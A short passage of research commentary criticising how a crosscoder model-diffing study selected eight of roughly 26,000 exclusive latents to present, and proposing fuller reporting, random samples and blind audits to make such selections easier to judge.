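Researchers choose which latents to test and which results to publish. The crosscoders for the two pairs of models from different developers had about 26,000 reserved latents in total. In their main text, Jiralerspong and Bricken present eight that passed their checks, which they describe as the most interpretable examples with clear effects. Each passed a steering test, which supports the individual findings, but because the eight were selected this way, they don't give a representative picture of how the models differ.

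The first filter matters most because the researchers looked for potentially concerning descriptions, and a reader who has politics or safety in mind will mainly find latents about those topics. As with ordinary SAEs, this filter can discard a latent with a clumsy description before anyone tests what the latent does.

This selection would be easier to judge if researchers reported how many candidates they tested and how many failed, and included a random sample of exclusive latents alongside the chosen ones. They could also have someone who does not know how the models differ try to work out the differences from the latents, as Kassem and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. That is a harder test than checking whether a latent fits a behaviour the researcher already knows about.
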